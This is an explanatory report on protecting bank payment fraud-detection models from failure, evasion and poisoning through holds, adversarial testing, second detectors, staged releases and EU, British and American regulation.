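Stand-in processing has two weaknesses as a defence against a faulty fraud model. It starts when a bank fails to respond, but a model that approves everything still responds on time, so the bank first has to notice the fault and disconnect itself. And if the network's stand-in model imitates the bank's past decisions, it may also learn the bank's mistakes, such as approving a certain kind of fraud that a poisoned model had approved for months. A low spending limit for each card doesn't have this second problem.

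### Holds and recalls

Holding a payment while someone checks it costs an honest customer less than refusing it, so a bank can hold payments that aren't suspicious enough to decline. Suppose the delay costs €1 and the check catches 80% of frauds. Holding a €100 payment is then better than approving it when

p × €80 > (1 − p) × €1,

or when p is above about 1.2%. The threshold for declining it was 4.8%.

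Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that buying time in this way could prevent more losses than better prediction. They cite a survey in which only 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before. They suggest that staff telephone the customer about risky transfers, using a number already on file, and accept that some legitimate high-value payments would then take 15 to 20 minutes instead of a few. They illustrate their argument with hypothetical banks and report no trial of holds.

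The evidence from Britain is also weak. Jagtiani and colleagues note that losses from authorised push payment fraud fell by 2% in 2024, to just over £450 million, while cases fell by 20%. They attribute this to better detection and intervention by banks. But British banks gained the power to hold suspicious transfers only at the end of October that year, so that power can explain very little of the fall.

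Losses have since risen. The British trade body's figures imply losses of about £310 million in the first half of 2026, up from an average of £225 million per half-year in 2024. Losses might have risen even more without the power, so the increase doesn't prove that it is useless. A useful test would compare similar suspicious transfers that banks did and didn't hold, and count how many honest customers had to wait.

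In Brazil, the receiving institution can hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 72 hours, and must then return the money or release it. The payment still arrives within seconds, but the recipient can't spend it. This can help when the sending bank's model has failed, because the receiving institution has different evidence, such as dozens of strangers suddenly paying into a new account. Until September 2025, the rule covered only personal accounts, so it would not have applied to the R$45 million that the C&M thieves sent to a company.

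If nobody holds the payment before it goes through, the bank can try to recall it. Pix's refund procedure used to reach only the first account that received the stolen money, which thieves could empty within seconds. Since 2026, it has been able to follow the money through later accounts. Banco Central do Brasil describes an algorithm that maps the likely path and automatically notifies the banks along it. Those banks block the money, investigate, and return it only from accounts where they confirm fraud. An honest shop that sold something to the thief should therefore keep its money, though it may have to wait for access to it. The 9.3% refund rate for 2025 predates the change, so it is a baseline for judging whether the tracing works.

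Holds and tracing affect innocent people too, and a wrong fraud marking can do more lasting harm than a short delay. Brazilian institutions must reject all Pix payments to and from a customer they have confirmed as a fraudster, except refunds. Under rules announced in September 2026, an institution that marks someone as a suspected fraudster must answer a request for review within seven days and cancel the marking if the evidence doesn't support it, according to O Dia's *BC altera regras do Pix e reforça medidas contra fraudes* (2026). But institutions don't have to tell customers about a marking until February 2027, so before then some people won't know they have a marking to challenge.

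## Controls on the model: testing, a second detector and approval of changes

Caps, circuit breakers and holds limit the damage once a decision system fails. A bank can also try to make failures rarer by attacking its own model before criminals do, comparing the model's decisions with a second detector's, and making harmful changes harder to introduce.

### Adversarial testing as a routine

Banks normally test a fraud model on past payments, which shows how well it would have caught criminals who were trying to get past an older model. In an adversarial test, people working for the bank pose as thieves and change their payments until some get past a copy of the current system.

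The bank first decides what these testers know. They can play an outsider, who has some stolen card numbers and sees only which payments go through. They can play a former employee, who also knows the model's features and when the bank retrains it. Or they can play an insider who has stolen a copy of the model. If only the insider succeeds, the bank should concentrate on protecting the model file. If the outsider succeeds too, the bank should also improve the model.

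The testers should change only what a thief could change, such as the amount, the time and the shop. FraudBench showed that the number of successful attacks depends heavily on this restriction. The testers should also have a limited number of cards, and lose a card when the bank would have blocked it. With unlimited cards they will eventually find a way through, and the bank won't know whether a real thief would have run out of cards first.

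The copy of the fraud-detection system that testers attack should include its rules, thresholds and allowlists. A payment that gets past the model may still break a rule, and one that the model would flag may get through because its payee is on an allowlist.

Accuracy is a poor way to report the results. On an ordinary day, the example bank's system makes 21,980 mistakes in 10 million payments, so it is 99.78% accurate. If it approved everything, it would make only 10,000 mistakes and be 99.9% accurate, but the bank would lose about €700,000 more.

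The bank should instead report how much money the testers would have stolen before someone stopped them, and how many legitimate payments the system would have blocked. It needs both figures to judge a defence. Suppose the testers could steal €900,000 from the current model but only €200,000 from a hardened one, which wrongly declines another 4,000 payments a day. Those declines cost €20,000 a day, and the hardened model saves €700,000 per attack. It is worth having only if such attacks come more often than once every

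€700,000 / €20,000 = 35 days.

If they are rarer, a cap on money leaving the bank is probably a cheaper way to limit the same loss.

A test in which every attack fails also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 failures the bank can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below 1%. At a 1% rate, a thief who tried 10,000 stolen cards once each would get about 100 payments through.

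How often a bank needs to test its model depends on how often the model changes. A bank that retrains weekly uses 52 models a year, so an annual test covers only one. Before each new version is released, software can replay every earlier successful attack against it and then run a short search for new attacks. The replay takes little effort but finds only weaknesses the bank already knows about. A longer test by people makes sense after a change of supplier or features, after a real attack, or before the bank offers a new type of payment.

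Testing for poisoning takes longer because the testers have to retrain the model. They can train one copy on data that includes their simulated frauds and another on the same data without them. The difference in which payments the two copies let through is the effect of the poisoning. The simulated thefts at the Italian bank could not isolate this effect.

The results are in effect instructions for robbing the bank, so few people should be able to read them.

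### The attacks that supervisors already require

Financial supervisors already require large banks to commission threat-led penetration tests. Specialists study which criminals are likely to target a bank and imitate their methods against its live systems, usually without telling most of the staff. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires institutions that the authorities select to undergo such a test at least every three years. The British equivalents are CBEST and STAR-FS.

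These tests can include a fraud model, but the testers don't have to attack it in the ways that FRAUD-RLA or the Italian simulations did. DORA's tests must cover critical or important functions, and payments are one of these at most banks. Testers usually try to break in. They might steal an administrator's login and show that they could change a threshold, which would be good preparation for the thefts that Visa described. They are much less likely to spend weeks learning which amounts the model accepts from a new device.

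UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for both British tests, with an emphasis on disruption at many firms at once and on having less time to respond. These scenarios come from the Bank's concern about criminals who use AI to find and exploit software flaws, so a test could include them without covering manipulation of a bank's own fraud model.

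A bank could partly close the gap by also asking the testers to use any method they like to get the system to approve a hundred pre-agreed payments that it should decline. But a bank that retrains its model weekly will release about 156 models in the three years between tests, so it would still need its own testing routine.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose the example bank buys a second fraud detector. Like the first, it misses 20% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate payments. The bank declines a payment when either detector flags it.

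If the two detectors' errors are independent, both miss the same fraud 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the errors always coincide, both still miss 20%, and the second detector is useless. Between these extremes, let m be the share of frauds that each detector misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

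m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 20% and ρ = 0.5, that is 4% + 8% = 12%.

The second detector also makes false declines. If these are independent of the first detector's, at least one detector declines 0.2% + 0.2% − 0.0004%, or almost 0.4%, of legitimate payments. The table shows a day at the example bank, with the usual costs of €100 per missed fraud and €5 per false decline. It excludes the price of the second detector.

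| Arrangement | Frauds missed | False declines | Cost a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One detector | 2,000 | 19,980 | €299,900 |
| Either can decline, all errors independent | 400 | 39,920 | €239,600 |
| Either can decline, misses correlated at 0.5 | 1,200 | 39,920 | €319,600 |
| Both must object, all errors independent | 3,600 | 40 | €360,200 |

The second detector saves the bank about €60,000 a day if the two detectors' errors are independent. But it costs more than it saves if their misses are correlated at 0.5, because it catches only 800 more frauds and turns away almost 20,000 more honest customers. It breaks even when both detectors miss about 10% of frauds.

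The two detectors are unlikely to miss frauds fully independently of each other. A fraud that closely resembles the customer's normal payments is hard for any detector to spot, and attacks designed against one model often work on another. The bank can estimate the correlation by counting how many past frauds both detectors missed, but the correlation may be higher in a deliberate attack. A better check is to run the payments that testers designed to fool the first detector through the second and count how many it stops.

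A second detector is more useful when the first one fails completely. In the earlier attack of 1,000 frauds a minute, a second detector that stopped 80% of them would have cut the loss from €12 million to €2.4 million. But like any extra check, it would not have helped against a mass rejection, and it could cause one itself.

The bank can avoid most of these problems by using the second detector only as an alarm. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second would flag about 15 payments a minute that the first had approved on an ordinary day. During an attack that fools only the first detector, that number would jump to about 815. A circuit breaker could react to the jump within a minute, and until then the second detector would not decline any payments. However, the bank would let through the 1,600 extra frauds a day that the second detector could have stopped. It could stop some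 of them by letting the second detector decline only large transfers to new payees, where a missed fraud costs far more than €100.

### What independence requires

Two detectors with different names can still fail together. For their errors to be largely independent, they should differ in four ways:

- **Data.** One faulty feed can mislead both detectors if they share it. They should also learn from different labels where possible, or a thief who poisons the label database will poison both models.
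- **Vendor.** Two products from one supplier may receive the same faulty update on the same day.
- **Method.** A second set of decision trees will probably make many of the same mistakes as the first. A detector that looks for suspicious links between accounts works from different evidence, so a thief who has found an acceptable amount and time of day hasn't necessarily fooled it.
- **Operator.** If the same administrator can change both detectors, one stolen login is enough to disable both.

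Different vendors may still share a component. Many software vendors build their products on other companies' AI engines, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, and a bank may depend on one of these companies without having a contract with it or even knowing about it. The Bank of England says members of the AI Consortium are looking for ways to make these supply chains more transparent.

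No bank can separate the two detectors completely, because both have to assess the same customers and payments. Each further step to separate them also adds cost. Using a different operator for each detector requires two teams, and a second feed of device data may cost more than the fraud it prevents.

### The receiving bank as a second check

The bank that receives a transfer comes close to meeting all four requirements without extra work by the sending bank. It has its own systems and staff, and it can see the payee's account, which the sending bank can't.

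If the 30,000 fraudulent payments in the half-hour attack went to 300 accounts, each account would receive 100 payments, worth €50,000 in total, from people who had never paid it before. A receiving bank could notice this with a simple rule. To limit each account to two payments, the criminals would need 15,000 accounts, which are much harder to collect.

The receiving bank's check is weaker for instant transfers because the bank has only part of the ten seconds to make it. It works better if the bank can hold the money after it arrives, as in Brazil. Thieves can also choose receiving banks with poor controls, or spread the money so widely that no single bank receives much of it. If both banks use the same supplier's score, the second check may repeat the first one's mistake.

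Since October 2025, before a customer confirms a transfer, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. This check doesn't depend on any fraud score. It helps against an altered account number on an invoice, but not against a scammer who gives the victim the account holder's real name.

### Releasing changes in stages

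A bank that changes its model every week has 52 chances a year to introduce a fault, and it changes rules and thresholds even more often. It can reduce the risk by putting each change through five steps.

First, someone other than the requester approves the change, and that person needs to see its effect as well as the new number. If someone enters a threshold of 4.8 instead of 0.048, the request looks almost normal, but replaying yesterday's payments with the new threshold would show declines falling from 27,980 to zero. An approver who handles fifty changes in an afternoon is unlikely to examine any of them properly.

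Second, the bank digitally signs the approved version, and the payment software loads only versions with a valid signature. The bank should sign the model, its list of features, its rules and its thresholds together. Otherwise someone could combine a model that outputs percentages with a threshold meant for scores from 0 to 1.

Third, the new version runs beside the old one without affecting any payments. For the supplier's update that doubled every score, this trial would show that declines would rise to about 58,000 a day. Investigators could then examine some of the payments that only the new version would decline, before any of those customers were turned away.

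Fourth, the new version decides a small share of payments, say 1%. If the doubled scores had got this far, the bank would expect about 24 declines an hour in this group instead of 12. About a dozen extra customers an hour would be affected, compared with 1,250 in a full release. The bank should choose the group by customer and keep the choice secret. If it chose individual payments at random, a thief whose fraud only the new version would approve could keep trying until that version decided one of his payments, which would take 100 attempts on average.

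Fifth, if declines or approvals go outside set limits, the software automatically restores the previous version. This is fast, but an attacker who knows a trick that worked on the old version could send a burst of obvious frauds to trigger the return. The limits should therefore apply to the difference between the two versions' results on similar payments, since such a burst would raise declines under both.

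| Step | Would stop | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve | One dishonest employee or stolen login; most typing errors | Criminals who control both people's computers |
| Signed version | A swapped or altered model file | A poisoned model that the bank itself signed |
| Run without effect | Scores that have changed their meaning | A backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear during the trial |
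| Small share of payments | Faults that appear only when decisions take effect | Missed frauds that customers report weeks later |
| Automatic return | A sudden change in declines after a release | Slow poisoning that has also affected the old version |

None of the five steps stops attackers from evading the model or forging approvals at the payment switch, because neither attack changes the model or its settings.

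If a new scam spreads on a Friday night, a bank that tests every rule for a week will lose money all weekend. The bank can allow one employee on duty to add an emergency rule that expires after 24 hours and can decline only a limited number of payments. This exception should apply only to rules that make the system stricter, so that a thief with the employee's login could block some customers' payments but could not get fraudulent ones approved.

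When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the bank may be unable to take any of these steps. Some suppliers will keep the old version running for a while if the contract requires it. The bank can also send the supplier the same invented payments every hour and compare the scores. A sudden change in the scores probably means that the model or one of its data feeds has changed. Around half of the firms in the British authorities' 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, according to the Bank of England. Many banks may therefore struggle to judge an update even when they know about it.

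### Resilience rules in the EU and Britain

DORA legally requires part of this. Banks and payment firms in the EU must record, test, assess and approve changes to their software and security settings, and check that each change has worked. All but the smallest must also test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. Both requirements should normally cover a fraud model that decides payments. But a bank could meet them with ordinary software tests, without running a trial on 1% of payments or testing whether the model can be evaded.

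DORA also keeps a bank responsible when it buys software, and it lets EU authorities oversee the technology suppliers they consider critical. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, mostly in cloud computing, telecoms and IT services.

The British regime for critical third parties has a similar purpose. It places duties only on suppliers that the Treasury has designated. They must manage the risks of changes to their services, map what those services depend on, rehearse their response to serious incidents and report such incidents to the regulators. A designated company that sold fraud scores as a critical service would have to plan its updates much more carefully.

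### Guidance on model risk

Supervisors also publish guidance on model risk, meaning the losses that can follow when a firm relies on a model that is wrong or misused. In Britain, the main document is SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. In it, the PRA says banks should keep a list of their models, have independent staff validate them and control changes. The PRA's slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describe SS1/23 as covering all types of model, so it includes fraud models.

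However, SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, according to an article on JD Supra, and the PRA suggests only that others may find it useful. A small bank or payment firm can therefore run a fraud model outside its scope. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) made a minor amendment in April that gives firms that newly receive this permission twelve months to comply.

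The PRA's *PS6/23* explains that SS1/23 deals with self-recalibrating models alongside other model changes. A bank within the scope of SS1/23 would therefore struggle to argue that its weekly retraining isn't a change.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, banks would normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes them start earlier, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Running the model on only 1% of payments would limit its use. Banks should also validate models they buy and consider whether several models rely on the same data or methods.

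The guidance's definition of a model covers a fraud score but not fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank could therefore validate its model thoroughly and leave its allowlist unexamined. The suggested tests include trying the model on new data and later periods, but not attacking it. The guidance is voluntary, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

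The guidance leaves out generative AI and agents. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), addressed these in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. It creates no new requirements either. According to National Law Review, examiners may look more closely at systems that release fraud holds, and adversarial tests are one way to check that controls work. One danger is a system that keeps running while taking inappropriate actions, as a fraud filter does during a mass approval. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that the OCC lists data and model poisoning as threats.

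Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or suppliers change how it behaves. A fraud model that retrains every week has much the same problem, but if it is neither generative nor an agent, the April guidance still applies to it. An American bank may therefore get more specific questions about an agent that reviews fraud alerts than about the model that raises them.

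Examiners can ask about more than the guidance covers. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) cites anonymous sources who said examiners had begun to ask banks about suppliers, kill switches and plans for failures. It names lending, identity checks and sanctions screening as higher-risk uses, but not payment fraud.

### The EU's exemption for fraud detection

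The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that judge a person's creditworthiness. The law makes an exception for AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", as quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

The Commission reads the fraud-detection exception narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. Checks for money laundering don't qualify, although they usually fall outside the credit category. A lender that also used its fraud score to set customers' credit limits would risk losing the exception. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

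The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which have not yet taken effect, will not apply to an ordinary payment fraud model. For high-risk systems, providers will have to take measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. They will also have to make the systems resilient to errors, for example with backup plans, and limit the harm from feedback loops in systems that keep learning from their own results. Other duties cover risk management, logging and human oversight.

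The main argument for exempting fraud models from the AI Act's high-risk rules is that banks already have many similar duties. Hogan Lovells reports that the European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. The authority also noted that financial law, notably DORA, already contains extensive requirements in areas such as cybersecurity and data governance. If fraud models were high-risk, banks would have to show compliance with two sets of rules on the same subjects. Banks also need to respond quickly to new scams, and more paperwork could slow them down, but the Act lets providers plan some changes in advance, so weekly retraining wouldn't necessarily require a new assessment each time.

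The first argument against the exemption is that criminals attack fraud detectors every day, yet the law will require protection against poisoning and evasion for credit models but not for fraud models. This gap remains under DORA, because a bank can meet DORA's testing requirements without trying either attack. Wrongful declines can also do serious harm, since someone whose bank rejects every payment may be unable to pay the rent. According to DLA Piper, the Commission's draft counts payment services among the essential private services.

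The criticism is convincing about testing, but abolishing the exception would probably change little. The exception applies only to the credit scoring category, and a model that only estimates whether a payment is fraudulent doesn't judge creditworthiness. To cover such a model, lawmakers would have to add payment fraud detection to the list as a separate category. They could address the weakness more directly by adding evasion and poisoning to the tests that DORA already requires, although a test every three years would still miss most versions of a model that changes every week.
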